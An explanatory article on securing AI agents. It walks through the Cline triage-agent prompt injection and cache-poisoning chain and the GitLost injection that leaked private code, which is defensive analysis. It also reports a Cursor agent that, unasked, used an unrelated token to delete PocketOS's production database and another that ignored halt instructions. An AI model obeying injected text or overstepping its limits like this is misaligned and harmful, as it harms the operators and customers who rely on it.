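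The n8n template in Dataki's *Secure AI agent webhook with HMAC, replay protection, and OpenAI GPT-5* puts most of these checks in a sensible order. It verifies the signature and timestamp, rejects unexpected fields, and only then starts the agent. However, it doesn't store event IDs, so a copy of a request sent 200 seconds later would start a second run. Dataki disclaims security expertise and advises a review before production use.

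For a support ticket, the shop's code should proceed as follows:

1. Verify the signature and timestamp on the raw body, and refuse the request if the secret is missing.
2. Look up the event's ID and ignore a repeat. This has to come after verification, or a stranger could fill the store with invented IDs.
3. Parse the body and validate it against a schema, a description of the fields and values that the shop expects.
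4. Pass on only the fields that the agent needs.
5. Label the customer's text as untrusted and keep it out of the system instructions.
6. Start the run with the permissions of an outside event.

A schema for the ticket might be:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["ticket_id", "customer_id", "message"],
  "properties": {
    "ticket_id": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1},
    "customer_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^C[0-9]+$"},
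    "message": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 10000}
  }
}
```

The schema rejects a customer number that contains a sentence, but it accepts any message of up to 10,000 characters, including a hostile one. It also permits fields that it doesn't mention. Dataki's template rejects such fields, which suits a sender that the shop controls. But an outside help desk may add a field at any time, and rejecting it would then block all tickets. Ignoring the extra fields is safer for the business, and step 4 keeps them away from the model.

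The model needs only the message, since the shop's code sets the ticket and customer numbers itself.

For the last step, the shop's code should set the agent's permissions by the type of event, never by anything in the message. A new ticket lets the agent look up that customer's orders and reply to that ticket. The agent can't schedule tasks, change its own configuration or message other agents. An employee who wants the agent to do more can log in and start a separate run. That run should not include the ticket's text unless it goes back to the ticket's permissions.

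## Cline's issue-triage agent: from a public issue to a publishing token

In December 2025, Cline, a company whose open-source coding agent has passed five million installs, set up an AI agent to sort and answer new issues in its GitHub repository. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, which is a public bug report or request. Verifying the sender of the events that started the agent would not have helped, because those events were genuine even if the person who wrote the issue was hostile.

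The agent ran in GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated jobs, such as tests and releases, on temporary machines. Developers define these jobs in files called workflows. Cline's triage workflow put the title of each new issue into a prompt and started Claude, Anthropic's model, with tools to run shell commands, edit files and browse the web. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the workflow had permission to read the repository and write to issues, but not to push code.

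### From the triage agent to the release of 17 February

Cline added its issue-triage workflow on 21 December 2025. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, soon noticed that a stranger could use it to reach the tokens Cline used to publish its software. Khan's *Clinejection* describes how instructions in an issue's title could get the agent to run the stranger's code, which could then plant files in a cache that the triage job shared with Cline's nightly release job. When the release job loaded those files, the stranger's code would run with access to the publishing tokens.

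Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. Khan tried to reach Cline three more times in January and February but received only a ticket number, and so published the findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens.

The next day, somebody wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have working Cline credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, a registry of editor extensions. Khan told Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old publishing token. But it had deleted the wrong npm token, and the exposed one still worked.

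At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program was identical to the previous version, but the package included a new script that installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. The security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) explains that the release was published from a user account and had no provenance record, a signed statement of which source code and build produced a package. Cline released a clean version about eight hours after the unauthorised one. By then, the unauthorised version had been downloaded about 4,000 times, probably in some cases by automated builds.

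Cline calls the added script benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install on someone's machine without asking, since it can run commands and stays active in the background. Likhith also cites a critical OpenClaw flaw, but it affected only versions before 2026.1.29, and the script installed the latest version. GitHub's advisory rates the incident as low severity, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). That rating seems fair for what happened, but the same token could have published a program that stole passwords.

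### What is confirmed about the theft

Khan tested only the first step, using a copy of Cline's repository and a personal API key. Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted command in every attempt, although the same model resisted nearly all attacks in the contest that OpenClaw's documentation cites. One possible reason for the difference is that running commands was part of the triage agent's job, so the request looked ordinary.

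Khan did not touch Cline's real cache or take any tokens. The later steps are plausible because Khan had already used the same cache technique in reports to other projects.

Cline confirms that the flaw exposed its npm token and that an outsider used the token. Its account of the cache explains only how an attacker could have obtained the token. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method this attacker used, although Snyk writes as if the attacker had exploited the flaw Khan found.

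Circumstantial evidence supports Snyk's version. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly release jobs failed in an unusual way that Khan recognised as a sign of Cacheract, a tool Khan had published to demonstrate cache attacks. Khan infers that someone had poisoned the cache, and regards the triage agent as the most obvious way in. Prompt injection of the triage agent is the most likely explanation for the theft, but it is not confirmed, because neither Khan nor Cline identifies an issue that carried the attack.

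### Which repairs would have broken the chain

#### Who can start the agent

Cline had configured the workflow to run for any GitHub user. Restricting it to maintainers would have kept a stranger's issue from reaching the model automatically, which alone would have broken the attack chain. But the restriction would also have removed most of the agent's value, since the agent was meant to answer strangers before a maintainer had time to. A maintainer could still have run the agent by hand on a hostile issue without noticing anything wrong.

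#### The title in the prompt

Snyk advises developers never to insert issue titles directly into a prompt, and compares the practice to pasting values into SQL. Removing the title from the prompt would not have been enough, because the agent has to read an issue to sort it, and the same words would have reached the model through a tool.

#### The shell

Khan recommended removing the agent's shell and file-editing tools, so that it could only read files and use a few necessary GitHub commands. This would have broken the attack chain Khan described, because an attacker had to run code to plant anything in the cache. It was also the least disruptive repair, since sorting issues doesn't require a shell. Cline now says that giving a model a shell in such a job is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

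An agent without a shell could still have posted misleading replies. It might also have leaked a secret from any file it could read, so the job should hold as few secrets as possible.

#### The shared cache

GitHub Actions jobs often need the same third-party libraries, so a job can store them in a cache for later jobs to load instead of downloading them again. Every workflow on a repository's main branch could read and write the same cache, even if its developers had never used caching.

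A job cannot overwrite an existing cache entry, but GitHub deletes old entries when the cache exceeds its size limit, so attackers could replace genuine entries once they were deleted. In November 2025, a month before Cline added its agent, GitHub started deleting old entries as soon as that happened instead of once a day, which made the attack much easier.

The triage job's limited permissions did not prevent any of this. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* explains that a workflow's permission settings control access to GitHub's API but not to the cache, so a job that appears read-only could still write to the cache. A developer who reviewed Cline's permission settings could easily have concluded that the agent was harmless.

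Cline no longer uses caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. If it had done this from the start, an attacker could still have run commands in the triage job and taken its Anthropic key, but could not have reached the publishing tokens by this route. Releases are slower without caches, but that hardly matters for a job that runs once a night.

SafeDep's article is about a later attack on TanStack, a family of web-programming libraries. On 11 May 2026, an attacker got in through a misconfigured job for outside code contributions and used the cache to reach the release job. No AI agent was involved. Rapid7 reports that 84 malicious versions of 42 packages appeared on npm within about six minutes.

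About six weeks later, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that a job can no longer write to the main branch's cache if an outsider can trigger the event that starts it. Under this rule, Cline's triage job could have loaded files from the cache but not planted any. But the rule depends on who can trigger the event, not on what the job reads. Scheduled jobs keep write access, so an agent that sorts the day's new issues every night could read strangers' text and still write to the cache. Release jobs should still avoid the cache for this reason.

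#### The publishing tokens

The tokens in the nightly job could also publish ordinary releases. OpenVSX and Microsoft's extension marketplace tie a token to the publisher, not to one extension, and Cline used a single npm package for both kinds of release. Khan recommended publishing nightly versions under separate names and accounts. An attacker who stole the nightly tokens could then have reached only the people who test nightly versions.

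Cline now publishes to npm with short-lived tokens that its release workflow obtains for each run. This change would have prevented the 17 February release from happening the way it did. Cline had removed the triage workflow eight days earlier, so if the thief got in through that workflow, the token was at least eight days old when somebody used it.

Short-lived tokens would not have stopped every step of the attack, because an attacker whose code is running inside the release job can use a fresh token immediately. TanStack already published with such tokens, and an attacker took one from the release job's memory.

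The old token also has to stop working. Likhith writes that all of Cline's earlier legitimate releases had used the short-lived method, while Cline says it adopted that method after the incident. Khan's account, in which the nightly job held a stored npm token, fits Cline's version better. In either case, npm still accepted the stored token. Cline had required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but anyone with the token could skip that step by publishing directly to npm.

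#### Revocation

If Cline had revoked the right npm token on 9 February, nobody could have used it to publish the release on the 17th. The token would still have been stolen, and an attacker who acted before Khan's publication would have succeeded anyway.

The mistake was easy to make because Cline checked npm's page of tokens for its organisation, which listed none and did not include the exposed token. Cline now tests revocation against the credential itself. The simplest test is to send a harmless request with the old token and confirm that npm refuses it. Cline could have done this on 10 February, when the anonymous message gave it a specific reason to doubt its first attempt to revoke the token.

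### GitHub Agentic Workflows: proposed writes and separate jobs

GitHub Agentic Workflows offers a different way to run such an agent. A developer describes a task in plain English, and a compiler turns the description into a GitHub Actions workflow with fixed limits. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that GitHub made the tool available to every repository on github.com on 28 October 2026.

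GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) starts from the assumption that the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. The agent therefore has permission to read from GitHub but not to write. If it wants to post a comment, it calls a tool that saves the proposed comment to a file. The following steps happen after the agent has finished:

1. Ordinary code checks the proposals against the developer's settings. It rejects types of change that the developer did not allow, enforces a maximum number of each, and removes secrets and unwanted links.
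2. A second model, in a separate job without write permission, examines the proposals for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds a threat, the workflow stops.
3. Other jobs make the approved changes. Each has only the permission it needs, so the job that posts comments can write to issues but cannot change code.

The settings for a triage agent might include:

```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
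  issues: read
safe-outputs:
  add-labels:
    allowed: [bug, question, feature]
    max: 1
  add-comment:
    max: 1
```

A stranger who controlled this agent could choose one of three labels and write one comment. The agent also runs in a container, an isolated environment where it can contact only approved internet addresses, and the keys for the model and the tools are kept outside it. Shell commands are therefore less dangerous than in Cline's workflow. However, each run needs at least one extra job, and the agent can't correct a failed write because the writes happen after it has exited.

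GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes further checks before the model starts. The workflow verifies the role of the person who triggered the event and cleans up the text of the issue. In public repositories, a filter on the agent's tools by default hides content written by anyone who is not an owner, member or collaborator. These defaults suit an agent that works for the maintainers, but a triage agent has to read what strangers write, so its developer would probably have to relax some of the defaults.

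### What the design still allows

Separating proposals from writes does not limit what the agent can read. In July 2026, Noma Security showed how to steal private code through an Agentic Workflow, an attack it named GitLost. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) explains that the agent answered public issues but could read the organisation's private repositories. Instructions hidden in an issue got it to post private content in a public comment.

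The agent didn't need to make a forbidden write to do this, because the developer had allowed it to comment. As in the Supabase demonstration, it had all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The second model checks for leaked secrets, but a passage from a private document may not look like a password or a key. A more reliable fix is to give an agent that reads public issues access to only the public repository.

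GitLost also shows that restricting who can start a run has limits, because a trusted person can start the agent on a stranger's text. The workflow began when an issue was assigned, normally by a maintainer or an automated rule.

GitHub acknowledges that an agent without secrets could still fill a project with pointless issues or post objectionable links. The limits on number and content reduce this risk, but they can't catch a polite comment that is wrong. The second model can also be manipulated, because it reads text that a hostile issue may have influenced.

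The cache needs separate attention because, in GitHub's diagram of a run, the agent's job saves its cache before the second model has examined anything. GitHub's June change prevents writes to the main branch's cache after events that outsiders can trigger, but scheduled agents are again an exception.

Developers can also weaken the design. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) warns that the protections do not cover custom jobs or write permissions that developers grant directly to a workflow. The compiler's strict mode rejects direct write permissions for the agent. A company that adopts Agentic Workflows should keep strict mode on and review every custom job as if a stranger could control its input.

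The shop could build the same separation around `post_reply`. The support agent would save a draft and stop. A small program that holds the Zendesk token would then remove any links and send the draft once, to the ticket that started the run. The program could also hold drafts that mention refunds until an employee has read them. A keyword list would miss some promises, so an employee should probably read every draft for the first few weeks.

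## n8n: a webhook parsing error that exposed the credential encryption key

The shop could build its support agent in n8n instead of writing its own program to hold the Zendesk token. In n8n, people assemble automated workflows by connecting boxes, called nodes, on a screen. Each node does one job, such as receiving a webhook, querying a database or running a language model with tools. According to n8n's *2026, built together*, 1.7 million people build with it every month.

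An n8n server needs a credential for each service it connects to, so a large company's server may store credentials for its cloud storage, customer records and payment systems. n8n encrypts these credentials, but in January 2026 the data security company Cyera disclosed a flaw that could let a stranger read both the encrypted credentials and the key that decrypts them.

### Where n8n kept the key

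n8n's *Set a custom encryption key* explains that n8n creates a random key when it first starts and saves it in its own folder. An administrator can instead supply a key in an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program. n8n encrypts each credential before writing it to the database, so a copy of the database alone is of little use to a thief.

In a standard Docker installation, however, the database was a file in the same folder as the key, so a backup of the whole folder would contain everything needed to decrypt the credentials. n8n advises administrators to back up the key somewhere else, such as in a secrets manager, because a company that loses the key loses its stored credentials too. Storing the key separately also protects against theft.

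### How a form request could name a file on the server

*Ni8mare* (Attias, 2026) traces the flaw, CVE-2026-21858, to n8n's web forms. Submitting a form starts a workflow, for example when a job applicant uploads a CV.

A web request can carry a Content-Type header that gives the format of its body, and n8n used this header to choose between two parsers. The file-upload parser saved each file at a random temporary location and recorded that location in the request's data. The ordinary parser handled all other formats and filled the request's data with whatever the sender had written.

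The code for forms did not check that the file-upload parser had run. A sender could declare another format and write the record of uploaded files themselves, including the files' locations. n8n would then copy any file it could read from its own disk and pass it to the next step of the workflow as the sender's upload.

Attias demonstrated the effect on a company knowledge base where employees added documents through a form and asked a chatbot about them. Attias got n8n to load its own database and settings file as documents, then asked the chatbot for the administrator's account details and the key. This didn't require tricking the language model, which was just answering questions about the documents in the knowledge base.

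n8n signed its login cookies with the same key. Attias could therefore forge an administrator's login and create a workflow that ran commands on the server, and the encryption no longer protected the stored credentials.

Some products use different keys for these two jobs. Twenty's *Key rotation* describes a business application that signs logins with one set of keys and encrypts stored data with another. A thief who gets only a signing key can't use it to decrypt the stored credentials. But Twenty keeps the signing keys in its database, encrypted with the encryption key, so someone who had both the database and the encryption key could still forge logins.

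### The fix and the delay in announcing it

Attias reported the flaw to n8n on 9 November 2025, and n8n released a fix nine days later in version 1.121.0. The security company Miggo analysed the patch and found that the file-handling functions now require the file-upload format.

n8n did not announce the flaw until January, seven weeks after the fix. n8n (2026) explains that it wanted customers to have time to update and feared widespread attacks if it published earlier. This is a common practice and probably did protect some servers. The drawback is that an administrator who saw only a routine release in November had no particular reason to hurry.

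Updating to version 1.121.0 wasn't enough to make a server safe. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) lists two other serious flaws that an attacker could combine with the form flaw, which n8n fixed in versions 1.121.1 and 1.121.3. For companies that couldn't update at once, the Centre passed on n8n's suggestion to restrict or disable public forms and webhooks.

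### How many servers were at risk

Cyera estimated that the flaw affected 100,000 servers. Independent counts varied widely:

- Censys, which scans the internet, found 26,512 exposed hosts with a vulnerable version.
- Shadowserver, another scanning organisation, found more than 105,000 vulnerable installations out of about 230,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Its estimate later fell to about 59,500.

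Besides a vulnerable version, an attacker needed a form they could reach and some way to get the file's contents back. n8n lists the conditions as an active workflow that starts with a form and a final form page that returns a file. That list seems too narrow, since Attias got the files back through a chatbot.

King (2026) argues in *The Ni8mare Test* that the danger was much smaller than headlines suggested. King works for the security-testing company Horizon3.ai, which checked its customers' systems and found none that an attacker could exploit, even among those running vulnerable versions. An internet search found about 70,000 n8n installations, but only 76 with n8n's chat component.

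The figure of 76 can't be the number of exploitable servers, because it leaves out forms that return a file directly and probably chatbots that a company built some other way. King also found that a logged-in n8n user could download the copied file from the record of the workflow's run. At a company with one n8n server for thousands of employees, an ordinary account might therefore have been enough to get the key. King is still probably right that most of the 100,000 servers lacked a suitable workflow.

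### Attacks on n8n after disclosure

Baines reports in *n8n Should Have More Than One CISA KEV Entry* that VulnCheck's decoy servers recorded attacks using the form flaw. VulnCheck added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 9 January, two days after Cyera's article.

The best-documented attacks used a different flaw, CVE-2025-68613, which let a logged-in user run commands on the server. Akamai saw Zerobot, a network of hijacked machines, using it in January 2026. CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 11 March and, according to Intel 471, gave US federal agencies two weeks to fix it. VulnCheck still found more than 14,000 vulnerable servers that month.

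Baines thinks attackers were probably combining the two flaws. Other reports had linked the second one to MuddyWater, an Iranian state-sponsored group that was scanning for many vulnerabilities at scale. Such a group probably would not have had valid logins for so many servers, but the form flaw could supply them. Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) confirms that a working demonstration of the combination was public from the first day.

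This is a reasonable inference, but attackers can also guess or steal passwords. A decoy server can show that somebody tried an attack, but not whether it worked on a real company's workflow. King had predicted such probing and warned against treating it as evidence of widespread damage. The number of companies that lost credentials through the form flaw is unknown.

### A rule for parsing inbound requests

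MITRE's *n8n Vulnerable to Unauthenticated File Access via Improper Webhook Request Handling* (2026) classifies the fault as improper input validation. More specifically, each endpoint should accept only one format and keep the sender's data separate from data the server recorded. n8n put both in the same place, so later code couldn't tell them apart.

Suppose the shop adds a form for customers to send a photo of a damaged kettle. In Flask, a Python web framework, the receiving code could be:

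```python
from pathlib import Path
from uuid import uuid4
from flask import Flask, abort, request

app = Flask(__name__)
app.config["MAX_CONTENT_LENGTH"] = 5_000_000
UPLOADS = Path("/srv/uploads")

@app.post("/damage-report")
def damage_report():
    if request.mimetype != "multipart/form-data":
        abort(415)

    photo = request.files.get("photo")
    message = request.form.get("message", "")
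    if photo is None or not 1 <= len(message) <= 10_000:
        abort(400)

    path = UPLOADS / uuid4().hex
    photo.save(path)
    queue_report(message, path)
    return "", 202
```

The function rejects a request in any other format before reading the contents. Flask keeps uploaded files in `request.files` and ordinary fields in `request.form`, so a text field can't pass for a file. The server generates the path itself and doesn't use the customer's filename. `queue_report` is a placeholder for the shop's own code, which receives only the two values it needs.

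Signature checks wouldn't have helped n8n here, because anyone may submit a public form and visitors have no shared secret to sign with. Attias recommends requiring a login for every form, which makes sense for forms that only employees use.

It would also help if the program that receives public requests couldn't read the key. n8n doesn't allow this, because even the processes that only handle webhooks need the same key as the main server. The shop could put its own small receiver in front of n8n, on a separate machine with no stored credentials, and have it pass on only the fields the workflow needs. A parsing mistake in the receiver could then expose files on that machine but not n8n's files.

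### Encrypting stored credentials

n8n's practice of storing credentials in encrypted form is an example of encryption at rest. Good designs also detect tampering and make it practical to change the keys.

#### Authenticated encryption

Ordinary encryption hides a secret but may not reveal whether someone has altered the stored copy. Authenticated encryption does both. AES-GCM, a common method, takes a key K, a nonce n (a value that must never repeat under the same key), the secret m and some context a. It produces the encrypted text c and a tag t:

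```
(c, t) = Encrypt(K, n, m, a)
```

Decryption needs the same key, nonce and context as encryption. If any of them differs, or if somebody has changed c or t, the tag doesn't match and the program gets an error instead of the secret.

The context isn't secret, but it ties the encrypted text to where it is stored. Suppose the shop stores the support agent's token as record 17 and an administrator's token as record 18, and uses the record number as the context. An attacker who can write to the database but has no key might copy record 18's encrypted token over record 17's to give the agent an administrator's rights. Decryption would then fail, because the program supplies 17 as the context but the token was encrypted with 18.

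If a nonce repeats, an attacker may be able to learn about the secrets or forge a tag. Programs usually choose the nonce at random from 2⁹⁶ values. After q encryptions with one key, the chance of a repeat is about q²/2⁹⁷, or roughly one in nine billion after four billion encryptions, so a credential store is unlikely ever to have this problem.

#### Envelope encryption

If a single key encrypts everything, the program needs that key whenever it uses a credential, so the key is often on the same machine. Envelope encryption instead uses a data key to encrypt one record or one customer's records, and a master key to encrypt the data keys.

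The master key stays in a key-management service, which uses it to encrypt and decrypt small pieces of data but never releases it. To store a credential, the program encrypts it with a data key, sends that key to the service to be encrypted (or "wrapped"), and saves the encrypted credential and the wrapped key in the database. To use the credential, the program sends the wrapped key to the service, gets the data key back and decrypts the credential in memory.

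If each record has its own data key, a leaked key exposes only one credential. Using one data key per customer requires fewer requests to the service, but a leaked key exposes everything that customer has stored. With only a few tokens, the shop has little reason not to use one key per record.

#### Changing the master key

Suppose a company runs support agents for 2,000 shops and stores 50 credentials for each, with one data key per shop. This Python example stores one shop's token and then replaces the master key:

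```python
import os
from cryptography.hazmat.primitives.ciphers.aead import AESGCM

def seal(key, secret, context):
    nonce = os.urandom(12)
    return nonce + AESGCM(key).encrypt(nonce, secret, context)

def unseal(key, sealed, context):
    return AESGCM(key).decrypt(sealed[:12], sealed[12:], context)

def new_key():
    return AESGCM.generate_key(bit_length=256)

shop = b"shop:731"
record = b"shop:731/credential:17"

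# Store a token.
old_master, data_key = new_key(), new_key()
token = seal(data_key, b"example-token", record)
wrapped = seal(old_master, data_key, shop)

# Replace the master key. The encrypted token does not change.
new_master = new_key()
wrapped = seal(new_master, unseal(old_master, wrapped, shop), shop)

# The token is still readable.
assert unseal(unseal(new_master, wrapped, shop),
              token, record) == b"example-token"
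```

(To keep the example short, the program holds the master keys itself. In production, the key-management service would do the two steps that use them.)

Each wrapped key is 60 bytes long: 12 for the nonce, 32 for the data key and 16 for the tag. Replacing the master key for all 2,000 shops therefore rewrites about 120 kilobytes and leaves the 100,000 encrypted credentials unchanged.

If a single key encrypts every secret, the program has to decrypt and re-encrypt them all when the key is replaced. SingleStore's *Rotate the Encryption Key* describes a data-loading product that does this when it restarts, and recommends a new key every 90 to 180 days. OPSWAT's *Security & Encryption Keys* warns that operations that need the encrypted data are unavailable while its product replaces the key. That interruption may be acceptable for a few dozen secrets, but a support agent that runs day and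 night would have to stop until the replacement finished.

The company shouldn't destroy the old master key straight away, because last month's database backup contains data keys encrypted with it. Without the old key, nobody could restore the credentials from that backup.

Replacing the master key also does little about a theft that has already happened. Someone with the old master key and a copy of the database can still unwrap the data keys and read every token. The new master key doesn't change the tokens, so Zendesk will keep accepting a stolen one. After a theft, the company has to replace the tokens at the services that issued them, and generate new data keys before storing the replacements.

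### What encryption does and doesn't protect against

| Event | Key on the same server | Master key in a key-management service |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a database backup | Protects the credentials, if the backup doesn't include the key | Protects them |
| A file read reaches the database and the key | No protection | Protects them, unless the files include a login for the service |
| An attacker's code runs inside the program | No protection | No protection, but the service can log each request and cut off access |
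| An agent misuses a credential it may use | No protection | No protection |

A key-management service would have helped with the n8n flaw, described in the second row, because the master key would not have been in any file. But the program still has to log in to that service. If it does so with a password kept in a settings file, an attacker who can read the file may be able to use the password to have the service unwrap the data keys. Cloud providers can instead identify the machine and issue it short-lived credentials, which are harder to steal by reading files.

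Code running inside a program can do whatever the program does, including asking for decrypted credentials. *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reported attacks on Langflow, a visual agent builder similar to n8n. *The Langflow Vulnerability Is Not the Story* (Digital Matters, 2026) reported that the attackers immediately targeted environment variables that held OpenAI and AWS credentials and Langflow's own secret. Moving n8n's key from a file to an environment variable would therefore not protect it from an attacker who can run code.

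Hostile code can also get into n8n through add-ons, because users can install nodes written by other people. Dataminr reports that the security company Endor Labs found malicious packages posing as such nodes. If an administrator installs one, the attacker gets into n8n without having to exploit a flaw in it.

The program can also decrypt a credential for the wrong person. OSV's *CVE-2026-54305* (2026) describes three parts of n8n's enterprise edition that checked whether a user had logged in but not whether the credential or workflow belonged to that user. One user could therefore take over another's credentials. This did not require the encryption key, so a separate data key for each customer would not have prevented it unless the program had also checked who was making the request.

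In the last row of the table, everything works as intended. If a malicious ticket leads the support agent to send a bad reply, n8n decrypts the Zendesk token and uses it just as it would for a good reply.

### What n8n offers now

#### Key rotation

n8n now has two layers of keys. n8n's *Rotate encryption keys* explains that a data key encrypts the credentials, and the original key, now called the instance key, protects the data keys. The feature is on by default in version 3.0, which n8n released on 27 October 2026. Companies that host an older 2.x version themselves can turn it on.

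Unlike in the example above, n8n can replace the data key but not the instance key. After a rotation, it uses the new data key for anything it saves, but re-encrypts an old credential only when somebody next updates it. This avoids downtime and limits how much new data an old data key can expose. Rotating the data key doesn't help if someone has the instance key, because that key unlocks all the data keys in the database.

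If the instance key leaks, the company has to set up a new n8n server with an empty database and move its workflows and credentials across. The export temporarily writes every credential to disk unencrypted. The company also has to recreate users, projects and many settings, which don't transfer. n8n also tells administrators to replace the credentials at their source.

A company that exposed a vulnerable form to the internet in 2025 should consider doing all of this even if it updated promptly. The update fixed the flaw but didn't change the key or the stored tokens. If the company can't rule out an attack from the server's logs, it would be sensible to replace the most powerful tokens first.

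#### External secret stores

n8n can also fetch credentials from an outside store, such as AWS Secrets Manager or HashiCorp Vault, but n8n's *Use external secret stores* limits this to enterprise plans. The credentials themselves are then not in n8n's database, and the company can replace or revoke them in one place.

The running program still receives the actual secret. Workato's *Secrets management for connection credentials* describes how a competing automation service requests the secret, receives the decrypted value from the store, and logs in with it. Keeping the secret away from the agent altogether requires a different design, a credential proxy.

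n8n also stores its login for the external store in its own database, encrypted under its own keys. Someone who obtained the database and the instance key could decrypt that login and might then fetch the secrets directly. The company should therefore configure the store to accept requests only from the n8n server's network address, and to release only the secrets that its workflows use.

#### Safer defaults

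Version 3.0 also changed other defaults. According to n8n's *v3.0 Breaking changes*, n8n now loads unverified add-ons only if the administrator allows them, and a workflow that starts from a Slack message won't run without the secret for checking Slack's signatures. In late November, n8n added a single settings page that controls which nodes and credentials each team can use. The shop could use it to restrict the Zendesk token to the support team's workflows.

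## The PocketOS deletion: a valid token with too much authority

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes booking software for car rental companies. No attacker was involved. The agent used a valid token, and the hosting company, Railway, carried out the request like any other.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He says the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the company's systems. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the disk storage that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway a single request. The deletion took nine seconds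 and removed the production data along with the volume's backups.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived for their cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies reconstruct later bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

### Which token it was, and what came back

Both first-hand accounts say the agent used a Railway token. Crane writes that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains (web addresses) with Railway's command-line program. Abdelwahab's statement for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the token was stored on the user's machine. A single request deleted both the volume and its backups. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) contradicts these accounts.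 It says the agent found an AWS key in the codebase, used it to reach the database, and then looked for the backups and deleted those too. It also suggests that a security vendor's product could have stopped the incident by flagging the AWS key, which did not exist.

Crane wrote that account before the data came back. Tom's Hardware (2026) quotes a message from Crane dated 27 April saying that Railway had recovered it. Abdelwahab says that PocketOS got all its data back. He also says that Railway keeps its own offsite backups of every customer's data, and that the deletion only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He doesn't say which copy Railway used.

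### Controls that would have stopped the deletion

#### Separate credentials for test and production

PocketOS had separate staging and production environments, but the token worked in both. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If every credential the agent could reach had worked only in staging, it could have made the same guess and deleted no more than some test data.

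A staging credential alone would not have been enough, because the agent could also read other files on the machine. PocketOS would have had to keep its production tokens where the agent could not read them, such as under a different user account or behind a credential proxy.

Fortune (2026) reports a similar mix-up. Claude Code destroyed the engineer Alexey Grigorev's live website, including a database with years of course data, after a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which system was real. Such mistakes are easy to make in a configuration file, but the data is still protected if the production system rejects the agent's credential.

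#### Tokens limited to their purpose

Railway offers four kinds of access to its API, from broadest to narrowest:

- An account token works for everything in the account.
- A workspace token works in one workspace, which can contain several projects.
- A project token works in one project, and the customer can restrict it to one environment.
- OAuth gives an outside application the particular permissions that a user has approved.

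PocketOS's token was an account token. Crane says Railway gave no warning of how much the token could do. Abdelwahab concedes that the process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the work required.

He also says that the right scope existed, which is only partly convincing. Workspace and project tokens work only within their own workspace or project, but he doesn't describe a way to limit them to one kind of operation. Custom domains usually belong to a production site, so PocketOS might reasonably have created a token for its production environment, and that token could probably still have deleted the production volume. For this job, PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains. OAuth might have allowed that, but Railway designed it for outside applications, not for a company's own scripts. Crane wants companies to be able to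 restrict tokens by operation, environment and resource.

#### Approval outside the agent

Railway's API deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name would add little protection, since an agent that can send a volume's ID can also send its name. A message to the owner's phone is much better, as long as the agent can't read it.

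It also helps if the approval doesn't depend on the agent's own software. Cursor's Plan Mode is meant to prevent changes until the user approves them. According to Crane, a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode in December 2025, after an agent had deleted files and stopped programs despite instructions to halt. A check at Railway would apply to any program that sent the request.

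Railway had protections elsewhere. Its own agent, for instance, holds destructive changes for the user to review. The Cursor agent bypassed these protections by calling the API directly. Railway's Guardrails feature would not have blocked the deletion either, because its only two policies at the time restricted public domains and public network connections.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which has a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. He writes that this makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent that can also run shell commands and read a token from a file can bypass the server.

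#### Delayed deletion

Users who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the API now has the same delay. PocketOS could have used that delay to undo the deletion, since Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

A delay is probably the easiest of these controls to implement, and it doesn't require anyone to judge in advance whether a deletion is a mistake. But it only helps if someone notices the mistake before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a rarely used volume on a Friday evening, a 48-hour delay will end before anyone is back at work on Monday.

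A hosting company could combine these checks in the code that handles deletions:

```python
def delete_volume(volume, token):
    if volume.environment not in token.environments:
        raise PermissionError("Token not valid here")
    if "volume:delete" not in token.operations:
        raise PermissionError("Token cannot delete volumes")

    if volume.environment == "production":
        return ask_owner(volume)
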